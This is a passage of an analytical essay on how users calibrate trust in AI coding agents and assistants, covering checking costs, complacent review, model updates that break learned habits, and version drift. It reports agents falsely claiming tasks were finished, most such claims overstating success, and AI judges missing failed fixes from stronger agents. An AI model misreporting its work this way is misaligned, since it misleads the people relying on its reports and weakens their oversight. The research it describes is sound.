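Effort seems to matter as well as belief. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used an AI's suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A developer with a long queue of work could therefore let a fault through even though she suspects it.

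People may also check less because they have lost confidence in themselves. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Their trust in the model generally rose during the session, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. Those whose confidence fell were more likely to edit passively, and those whose confidence recovered reviewed more. These results may not apply to supervising an agent, which is a different task from writing an essay, and passive editing could have caused the loss of confidence rather than the reverse. But a developer who no longer thinks she could write a migration better than the agent would have less reason to question the agent's version.

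### When the agent's report is the only evidence

As a developer reads less of the agent's code and fewer of its commands, she relies more on the agent's reports about its work. Yang and colleagues found that these reports are often wrong in places, so they can mislead her as she learns how reliable the agent is.

Suppose an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks, reports five of the failures, and describes the other 15 as successes. A developer who relies only on its reports would estimate a failure rate of 5%. That is well below the 12.5% at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example, so she would stop checking. But 15 of the 95 reported successes are faulty, or nearly 16%, so she should check all of them.

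More experience doesn't correct this error, because the mistaken reports seem to overstate success much more often than they understate it. If the mistakes were random, they would partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims and found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. These claims all came from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. People are probably more likely to object to a false success than to a false failure, so the true share could be lower.

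A quick look at the work may not expose the problem, because a false claim often comes with real progress. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Both sets of tests had passed, so a developer who glanced at the results would have felt that she had checked the work.

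Some users already know to discount these reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim include some with only minor errors, such as a miscount of the items on a to-do list, which wouldn't lead someone to accept broken work. The sessions they studied came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and may not be typical of company projects. But discounting every report by the same amount wouldn't tell a user which ones are wrong. To find out, she has to check some of the work they describe.

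### When is it reasonable to check less?

Some decline in checking is desirable. By the checking-cost rule, a user should stop checking a kind of task once the assistant is reliable enough at it. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described something similar: they checked less when little was at stake, and one said of the AI, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." On this view, calling every skipped check complacent ignores the time and effort that checking takes.

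The argument can even justify approving commands unread. In the earlier example, about one prompt in 500 was harmful. If a harmful command takes four hours to put right, approving a prompt without reading it costs 28.8 seconds on average. Reading it might take 10 seconds, so a developer who catches every harmful command should read them all. But if she catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, reading saves her just 3.9 seconds on average and isn't worth the time. A developer who has become bad at checking can therefore be right to stop. That doesn't make her original loss of attention reasonable, and she would do better still if she could learn to read prompts properly. (The testers' figure probably includes people who never read the command, so careful reading should catch more.)

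Records of code review show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects during seven months of 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth:

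| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Returned with a request for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Approval of the agents' pull requests rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is some evidence that the rise wasn't just due to better code from the agents.

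Yu, Jia and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. The argument isn't convincing, because a reviewer with good reason to think the code is more reliable should inspect it less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection. People mostly comment when they find something to change, so even a very careful reviewer will comment less on better code. The study didn't measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

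Looking at which checks people drop would give better evidence. A developer who is saving time sensibly should drop checks where the agent is reliable and mistakes do little harm, so she would skim its tests but still read its migrations. If she reads both less and less at the same rate, her attention is probably slipping. Wu and colleagues' respondents were somewhat more careful with sensitive files than with internet access, which is a sign of judgement, but a fifth often approved access to sensitive files without looking closely.

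A sensible user would also start checking again when she had reason to. Researchers could test this by making an agent less reliable at one kind of task, without telling its users, and measuring how soon they noticed. A user who had stopped checking entirely might never notice a fault that isn't obvious. If a fifth of the results were now faulty, a user who still checked one result in ten would find the first fault after about 50 tasks on average. Spot checks can therefore reveal that the agent has changed, as well as catch individual faults. A user who has stopped making them has gone further than the checking-cost rule alone would suggest, unless she has some other way of finding out about the change.

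People who choose not to check should also know that they haven't checked. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said of careless acceptance, "I know I am doing it", and called it a problem of discipline. But another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In the programming experiment, many participants who missed a silent fault had checked. They ran generic tests that couldn't have revealed the fault, or misread evidence of it, and then reported high confidence. The argument that skipping checks saves time doesn't apply to them, because they spent time checking.

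### After a visible error

An obvious mistake can restore a user's attention quickly. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees recalled an AI citing a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". The programming experiment tested how long this effect lasts. Participants caught a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants caught silent faults about equally often before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, it faded far too soon, because by the formula used earlier, someone who has seen one failure and one success should estimate the failure rate at 50%.

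Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they caught rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. They also had more practice by then, so the feedback may not explain the whole increase.

Users can also overreact to an error. A developer who has watched an agent break her build may decide never to let it near the build again, much as the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's example rejected automated controllers. That is undertrust if the agent usually gets such tasks right. How long she should stay cautious depends on how much harm another mistake would do. If the agent gives her ten good sets of tests and then a bad one, her estimate of its failure rate rises to about 15%, above the 12.5% at which checking tests is worthwhile, and four more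 good results bring it back below. After the same record with migrations, where the threshold is about 3.1%, she would need 52 more good results, so she is justified in still checking migrations months after one failure.

Checking four more sets of tests takes only 20 minutes, but if she writes the tests herself from then on, her estimate stays at 15% however good the agent is. Obvious failures are the most likely to make her give up, while failures she doesn't notice don't affect her estimate. After a year, she may well undertrust the agent on tasks where its mistakes are easy to see and overtrust it where they are hidden.

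## Why can a better model make an experienced user worse off?

Even a user who keeps checking sensibly has only learned where one model fails. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system's predictions of which patients will soon be back in hospital to decide whom to enrol in an expensive support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she knows she can follow its advice on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she keeps following the advice on these patients.

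Per 100 patients, the old system made five mistakes and the new one makes two. But if the doctor used to catch four of the five and now catches neither of the two, her bad decisions rise from one to two per 100 patients.

### When is an update compatible?

In software engineering, a new version is backward compatible if programs written for the old version still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to a user's trust model. Call the old AI h₁ and the new one h₂. For an input x, m(x) is true if the user trusts the AI, and A(x, h(x)) is true if the AI's answer is right. An update is locally compatible with this user's trust model if, for every x:

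m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

This condition means that the new version is right wherever the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. It allows new mistakes elsewhere, because the user doesn't rely on the AI there.

A developer with thousands of users can't keep track of what each of them trusts. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, whoever is using it:

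A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)) for every x

Hardly any update to a real system will meet this standard, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Counting A as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adding up over all inputs:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Some later research reports the share of right answers lost, which is 1 − C. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls this the negative flip rate.

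Two updates with the same accuracy can have different scores. If an AI improves from 80% to 85% accuracy, it may keep all of its right answers and score 1. But the errors it makes after the update could also all be on cases it used to get right, in which case it loses 15 of every 80 right answers and scores 0.81.

Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility score for simple classifiers that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained each classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. All six replacements were better at telling the two outcomes apart, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A classifier trained on only 200 examples probably gets many cases right by luck, so these scores may be lower than for a typical update. Still, they show that training only for accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility.

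### The update game

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people by having players of the box-sorting game work with Marvin for 150 rounds. An update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

With the usual payoffs of 4 cents gained or 16 lost, a player who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average if Marvin were 80% accurate (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per round.

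Some players got an update that left the pattern of Marvin's errors unchanged. Others got a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern. For example, if he had been wrong about blue squares, he might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, after which he made errors on boxes he used to get right.

Compared with players who got no update, those who got a compatible update did better and those who got an incompatible one did worse, even though the incompatible update made Marvin more accurate. Scores in the incompatible group had levelled off by round 75, fell after the update, and levelled off again once players had learned the new pattern.

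The payoffs show why the incompatible update was so damaging. Suppose a player knows the old pattern perfectly and doesn't adapt. After a compatible update, she still accepts only right answers and earns 3.2 cents per round, which she can raise to 3.4 by learning the narrower pattern. After an incompatible update whose errors all fall outside the old pattern, she accepts Marvin's answer on 80% of boxes, including the 15% where it is wrong, so she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round. A newcomer who accepted every answer would earn 1 cent, so the experienced player does worse than the newcomer until she learns the new pattern.

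The players were at least in a good position to relearn because they got feedback after every decision, while a developer who has stopped checking her agent's tests gets much less feedback.

### Checking the wrong half

We can now return to the user with 100 tasks, 50 of kind A and 50 of kind B. The assistant was 98% reliable on A and 60% on B, a check took 5 minutes, and a missed error wasted 40. An update now makes the assistant 80% reliable on A and 99% on B, so its average rises from 79% to 89.5%. These are the total minutes for each way of checking:

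| What the user checks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 500 |
| Nothing | 840 | 420 |
| Only B | 290 | 650 |
| Only A | 1,050 | 270 |

If the user who had learned to check only B keeps doing so, her total time rises from 290 minutes to 650. She spends 250 minutes checking B, which is now nearly always right, and loses 400 minutes to the ten errors in A because she doesn't check it.

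The update helps a user who knows only the assistant's average accuracy, even though it hurts one who could tell the two kinds of task apart. Before the update, the average was 79%, and she checked everything because checking is worthwhile below 87.5%. After the update, the average is 89.5%, so she stops checking and her total time falls from 500 minutes to 420.

If the experienced user relearns and checks only A, she spends 270 minutes, only 20 fewer than before the update, although the assistant now makes half as many errors. She was already catching most of the old errors, so she had less to gain when they disappeared. If she doesn't relearn, she loses 360 minutes on every 100 tasks.

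Her checks won't alert her to the problem. She checks only B, where she used to find about 20 errors in 50 tasks and now finds one at most in a typical batch. She could reasonably conclude that the assistant has improved and stop checking B as well. That would bring her to 420 minutes, the same as the user who knows only the average. To get to 270, she has to resume checking tasks she stopped checking long ago because the assistant nearly always got them right.

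The totals leave out the time to fix errors she catches immediately. The new model makes 10.5 fewer errors per 100 tasks, so if each fix took more than about 34 minutes, the update would save her time even if she kept her old habits.

### What a compatibility score can hide

In the example, the old model got 49 A tasks and 30 B tasks right. If errors are independent within each kind of task, the new model gets 80% of those 49 right and 99% of those 30, or 68.9 of the 79. The compatibility score is therefore about 0.87. It is only 0.80 on the A tasks, where the user trusted the model.

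This harmful update gets a higher overall compatibility score (0.87) than no update at all would (about 0.84). If we ran the old model a second time on the same tasks, with independent errors again, it would repeat 98% of its successes on A and only 60% of its successes on B, which gives it a score of about 0.84 with itself. So although 0.87 might seem low enough to warn a developer, the overall score can't be relied on to identify a harmful update.

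The score on the A tasks gives the right answer, because there the old model scores 0.98 with itself and the new one scores 0.80. To tell whether an update will hurt users, a developer therefore needs the overall score, the score on tasks that people tend to leave unchecked, and a second run of the old model to show how much of the difference is chance.

### Errors that are harder to catch

The example also assumes that the user's checks catch every error by the new model. Evidence from AI judges suggests that a better model's errors may be harder to recognise. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had language models judge whether coding agents had fixed real problems in software projects, and compared their verdicts with the results of each project's tests. The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix when a more capable agent had written it, even among fixes for the same problem.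 A follow-up with a different agent program showed the same association.

If people have the same difficulty, an experienced user could be worse off even after relearning. Suppose she caught all of the old model's errors but catches only half of the new model's. Checking A would now take her 250 minutes and she would still miss five errors, bringing the total to 470 minutes, including the occasional error in B. Checking nothing would reduce the total to 420 minutes, still well above the 290 she spent before the update. To get back to 290, she would have to catch at least 95% of the errors in A.

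Li's judges were language models, which may share blind spots with the agents they judged, and human reviewers haven't yet examined the same fixes. Still, a developer who has learned to spot an agent's bad code by its clumsiness has reason to worry when a new version writes more elegantly.

### How much do models change between versions?

Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, or about one every two months (Guo, 2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*). At one migration a week, a developer would check about eight before the next version arrived, but by the more lenient of the earlier calculations, she needed 31 clean migrations before she could stop checking.

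Studies that ran two versions of a model on the same tasks give a rough idea of how many right answers are still right after an update. They measured models rather than users, so they show how much users have to relearn but not how well users relearn it.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers only one task, judging how relevant a document is to a search query. Of the judgements on which Llama 3 had exactly matched the human label, Llama 3.1 got only 6.7% wrong, but GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements wrong. Someone who went back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so reversing an update can also disrupt users who have got used to the newer model.

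Updates can cause errors on easier tasks as well as the hardest ones. Sheng and Lu studied small open models, one of which correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. On short programming problems, each of five updates broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 answers that the old model had right. The models always picked their most probable next word, so random sampling didn't cause these losses. The old model's uncertainty only partly explained which answers were lost, and it explained less on harder tasks. A user therefore can't assume that an assistant will still succeed after an update at tasks it used to handle easily. However, the models were far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, where the losses may be smaller too.

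A new model can also do worse because of the software around it. A coding agent runs a model inside a program that supplies its instructions and tools, and the program's developers have often adjusted it to the old model. *AgentSPEX* (2026) tested two existing agent programs on 500 software problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6. The share of problems solved fell from 78.0% to 71.2% for one program and from 76.8% to 75.6% for the other. The smaller drop is only six problems and could easily be chance. The larger one is harder to attribute to chance, but *AgentSPEX* introduces a rival system, so the researchers had an interest in showing that existing ones are fragile.

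### The same work, a different verdict

People also ask assistants for judgements that aren't simply right or wrong, such as whether a draft is good enough to submit. Here an update can shift the whole scale. Guo had twenty models review papers that researchers had submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 4. The table shows how often two pairs of versions gave a rating of 3 or 4, which counts as leaning towards acceptance:

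| Versions compared | Papers | Earlier version accepts | Later version accepts | Papers that moved down | Papers that moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

Chance can't explain a shift this large. When Guo reran the same four models on a smaller set of about 24 papers, one to five papers switched between accept and reject. Even when told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

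Neither version is obviously the better judge. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of their initial reviews at the conference, so Opus 4.6 was much more lenient than the humans and Opus 5.5 was somewhat harsher. Much of the difference came from the content of the criticisms. After Guo had a model rewrite them in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. According to another model, the paper's text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses from each version.

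A researcher who had used Opus 4.6 on her drafts might have learned to worry whenever it gave a rating below 3. That would have been a useful signal, because it gave such a rating to only 4 of 22 papers in the smaller set. Opus 5.5 gave one to 21 of 24, so the same rating would now tell her very little. If she used the assistant to choose the better of two drafts, she would lose less. On another 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73. (Two runs of the same version reached 0.87 or more.)

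Not every update makes a model harsher. In Guo's tests, OpenAI's models accepted few papers in every generation, and Opus 4.8 accepted slightly more than Opus 4.7. The direction was even less predictable in essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive models mark 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays out of 1,000:

| Change of version | Average change in marks |
|---|---|
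| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. Sonnet 4.5 marked essays 56 points below the human scores on average, so a teacher could have learned to add 56 points to its marks. If the teacher kept doing this after the update to Sonnet 4.6, the corrected marks would be 133 points too low on average, and a class whose writing hadn't changed would seem to have got much worse.

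If every mark shifted by the same amount, the teacher could correct for it by changing the number they add. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a new version can also rank pieces of work in a different order or lose the ability to tell them apart, and that these changes can happen independently. If two essays have swapped places, applying the same correction to every mark won't restore their order. Like Sunkavalli, the paper found that newer models aren't consistently harsher or more lenient.

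### Changes in format

Users also learn what form an assistant's output will take. A developer may pass it straight to another program, which fails if the assistant adds a friendly sentence at the top. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 prompts several times each on seven Claude models. Functions for database queries and logins stayed fairly stable across versions, but tasks that required JSON, a strict format for exchanging data, varied more. On some of the JSON tasks, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in metadata.

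The study is small and exploratory, and the researchers wrote the prompts to look for failures they expected. Format changes are easier to tolerate than the errors in kind A, because a program that can't read its input usually fails immediately, so the user loses some time but learns that something has changed.

### Changes without a new name

Users who know that a new version has arrived can decide to be careful for a while, but sometimes the assistant changes while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues, citing the company's own report, describe three faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude Sonnet 4's answers in August 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output.

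Single examples from users are hard to interpret. Chishti and colleagues describe a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, but the second failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change to Anthropic's systems. But identical prompts also gave different results in their repeated runs, so the second version may have failed by chance.

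In a better-known example, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This example is also weaker than it sounds because the original study explicitly compared different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Chishti and colleagues present the fall as drift without any change of version. Someone who knew the product only as "GPT-4" may not have noticed that the version had changed, but a company using a dated version could have avoided the change.

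Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes more systematically. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer a particular model to other software, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers flagged only large, sudden shifts.

Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four were on endpoints serving open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

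The method detects that something changed, but not what changed or whether users would notice. A host might have switched to a compressed copy of the model, which could make it less accurate, or merely moved it to different hardware. Pinning an assistant to one named version protects users only if the company serves the same model under that name and keeps it available. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off the study's access to Sonnet 4.

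Consumer apps can also change when the company alters the hidden instructions it adds to every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's assistant, on the social network X. Testing the underlying model alone might not have revealed such a change.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Switching to another company's assistant can disrupt a user's sense of when to trust an assistant as much as an update can. Models differ, for example, in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it didn't answer correctly.

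Suppose a user's assistant answers 60% of her questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and declines the rest. About 97% of its answers are right, so under the earlier assumptions about checking, she learns, correctly, not to check them. She then switches to an assistant that also answers 60% correctly but answers 20% incorrectly. Only 75% of its answers are right, so she should check them all. If she keeps her old habit, she will accept the wrong answers too.

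Leading models from different companies differ in this way. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score on the test, 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 67%. The overall score penalises wrong answers, so GPT-6 Astra must give fewer of them and decline more often.

A model can achieve a low rate of guessing by declining to answer nearly everything, so a low rate doesn't show that it knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the firm's results page, at 1%. How often a model guesses about facts also may not predict how often it calls a function that doesn't exist when writing code.

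The rate can also change sharply between one company's models. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who had learned to look up every fact from the older model would now be wasting some of that effort, but her checks would reveal the improvement. If she then stopped checking and a later version went back to guessing, she would have no checks to reveal the decline.

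## How much of a user's knowledge carries over to a new model?

When a developer's agent gets a new model, she still knows how databases work, how to test a migration on a copy, and where the agent's settings are. But she can't be sure that the agent still gets 19 in 20 migrations right, or that it still makes the mistakes she has learned to look for.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a trust model survives an update. As a working assumption, we can sort a user's knowledge into four layers, with the most durable at the top:

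| Layer | Example | After an update to the same assistant | After a switch to another company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge and ways of checking | A migration can drop an index, and comparing the indexes before and after will show it | Lasts | Lasts |
| Language-model assistants in general | They sometimes report success when a job has failed | Mostly lasts | Mostly lasts |
| One product | Which commands it runs without asking | Mostly lasts | Mostly lost |
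| One version | It gets 95% of migrations right and tends to forget default values | May not last | Lost |

These layers are inferred from scattered evidence, most of it not about trust. A single belief can also draw on several layers. A developer may keep her agent away from migrations because a bad one destroys data, because assistants in general struggle with unusual systems, or because the current version got two wrong in March. An update weakens only the last reason. If she has forgotten why she formed the belief, she can't tell whether to keep it after the update.

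### Phrasing habits in chat logs

The largest record of people's habits across a change of model is in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), which covers 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users of a public chat service between April 2023 and May 2024. The service offered GPT-3.5 throughout and added GPT-4 in October 2023.

The researchers separated the request in each session's opening message from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program that sorts these files", the program is the request and "please" is part of the wording. They then measured how much one message differed from another, using software that turns text into lists of numbers.

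People kept making new kinds of request but soon settled into a few ways of wording them. The researchers fitted curves for 2,032 longer-term users and estimated that, after 20 sessions, the average person had made about 14 kinds of request using only three or four kinds of wording. Most of those wordings had appeared within the first five sessions. Users also didn't converge on a common style with practice.

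Users' early habits lasted. Longer-term users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Polite people, though, would say "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this statistically, but early wording also reflects personality, so they can't fully separate habit from personality using the logs, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

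Of these users, 246 had more than three sessions with GPT-3.5 and later tried GPT-4. Their last few messages to GPT-3.5 were worded almost alike. Their first few messages to GPT-4 differed from those last GPT-3.5 messages about as much as a typical new user's early messages differ from one another. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the users had started exploring again.

The study compared GPT-4 messages with GPT-3.5 messages but didn't compare the GPT-4 messages with each other, so it doesn't establish that users were exploring. Someone who dropped "please" on the day of the switch and never used it again would produce the same result without exploring. Messages sent close together may also be more alike than messages sent further apart, whatever the model. A comparison with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 would show how much of the change came from the switch. These users also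 chose to switch, and they may have used GPT-4 for different kinds of task, which the study found people word differently.

Even if the 246 users did start exploring again, a change in how they worded prompts wouldn't show a change in how much they trusted the model. A user can rewrite all her prompts for a new model and still accept its answers without reading them. The models in the study are also very old by now. Still, the study makes it plausible that a new model can unsettle habits that had stopped changing, which gives some support to the view that knowing how to phrase prompts is specific to a model version.

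### The loss of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People had had plenty of time to get used to GPT-4o, which had been the default for almost 15 months. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for longer.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts on X from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on the model for work and 27% described emotional attachment, with some overlap. Users wrote that they had learned its quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built processes around its output. One user who ran a creative business called the loss "a huge blow to business".

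OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their existing uses to a new model. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

These accounts are consistent with the idea that knowledge of one version takes a lot of work to build and that an update can make it useless overnight. But they are weak evidence of how much people lost, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people campaigning for a model's return have a reason to stress the harm. They are also weak evidence of how often GPT-5 was wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had measured whether GPT-4o's successors differed from it in the ways users claimed. Many users had called the new models cold, but the study did not find that empathy had changed.

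Reactions on Reddit were similar, but they also show that users don't always experience a new model as a loss. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared posts before and after major releases. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5, and users complained about broken writing and coding workflows. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1. After Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points.

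The GPT-5 and Claude 4 releases differed in more than the model. OpenAI removed a model that people relied on, while Anthropic also made its coding agent generally available. Some of the anger at GPT-5 was therefore about having no choice of model, so we can't use that anger to estimate how much knowledge people had to replace.

People can also lose the information an assistant has saved about them. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several assistants, one participant stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had a record that he was "crazy about birds". The product stores this context, so it may well survive an update but not a move to another company. Other participants used each assistant for a different task, such as drafting with one and polishing with another, and would have to reconsider that division whenever either assistant changed.

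### Drivers whose cars change

Cars with driver-assistance features have the same problem, because manufacturers can change how a car behaves with a software update. In October 2015, a Tesla update allowed properly equipped cars to steer, change lanes and manage their speed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), some owners immediately took their hands off the wheel to find the system's limits. One admitted to ignoring warnings until the car swerved across a double yellow line towards an oncoming vehicle. Exploring a new system is a sensible way to learn about it, but only when mistakes do little harm.

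Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, documented six months of driving a Tesla Model S in *Autonomous Driving Systems* (Endsley, 2017). She had trouble with training, with forming an accurate mental model of the car, and with knowing which mode it was in. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), she cites that study in arguing that people may not notice that an AI system has changed, or may notice but be unable to update their mental models. One driver's experience can't establish how common these problems are, but Endsley had studied automation for decades, so an ordinary driver would probably have had at least as much trouble.

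The closest thing to a test of whether knowledge transfers between systems is Jimin Kim's 2024 dissertation on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*. Drivers' understanding of a new system was linked to the features it shared with one they already knew. They had difficulty where the two systems were inconsistent, so old knowledge can hinder people as well as help them.

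Drivers' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a new system. People who tried a new collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it than people who hadn't, but didn't understand it better. People who tried a system that helped control the car understood it better than those who hadn't, but weren't necessarily more confident.

Jimin Kim measured understanding and confidence rather than trust. But if the findings carry over to assistants, updates will cause the most trouble when the assistant seems the same but behaves differently. This is usually the case when a language model is updated, because the box the user types into looks the same as before.

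AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) describes a study in which the American motoring organisation tested 39 drivers six times over their first six months of using adaptive cruise control. Researchers could test users of an assistant in the same way, before and after an update, to track how much of their knowledge carries over.

### Developers who change models

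In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, forcing developers to switch models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in Claude Code. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the ban to less than 1% during it, when most named Opus 4.8.

The switch made little visible difference. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5 as the comparison group. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the ban, so its users had hardly begun to learn it, and many were probably going back to a model they already knew.

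Hua's data on five ordinary upgrades are more useful here. They cover 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they moved to a newer model:

| Measure | Change after upgrading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged within a week | −0.9 percentage points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Time from opening to merging | +2.4% | −2.1% to +7.2% |
| Pull requests that failed an automated check | +0.3 percentage points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

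The developers also gave the new models much the same kind of work as before. Either their knowledge carried over well, or they acted as if it had. We can't tell which from merge rates, because developers were mostly approving their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study of the ban, the pull requests' authors did 95% of the merging themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. A developer who kept checking the wrong tasks after an update could still merge as many pull requests as before, and as quickly.

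The automated checks are better evidence because they don't depend on the developer's opinion. They suggest that upgrading didn't lead people to submit much more code with obvious faults. But they catch only what somebody thought to test for, and a missing index would probably pass.

Many people who build software on top of language models also seem to assume that what they know will carry over. *When the Model Retires* (Hyungjin Lukas Kim, 2026) examines 5,139 code changes that appeared to move a project off a model or service its provider was retiring. Only 8% changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Most projects seem to have changed the model's name and little else, though some developers may have tested the new model without saying so, and human coders judged only 62% of these changes to be genuine migrations.

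### Habits of the agent, habits of the user

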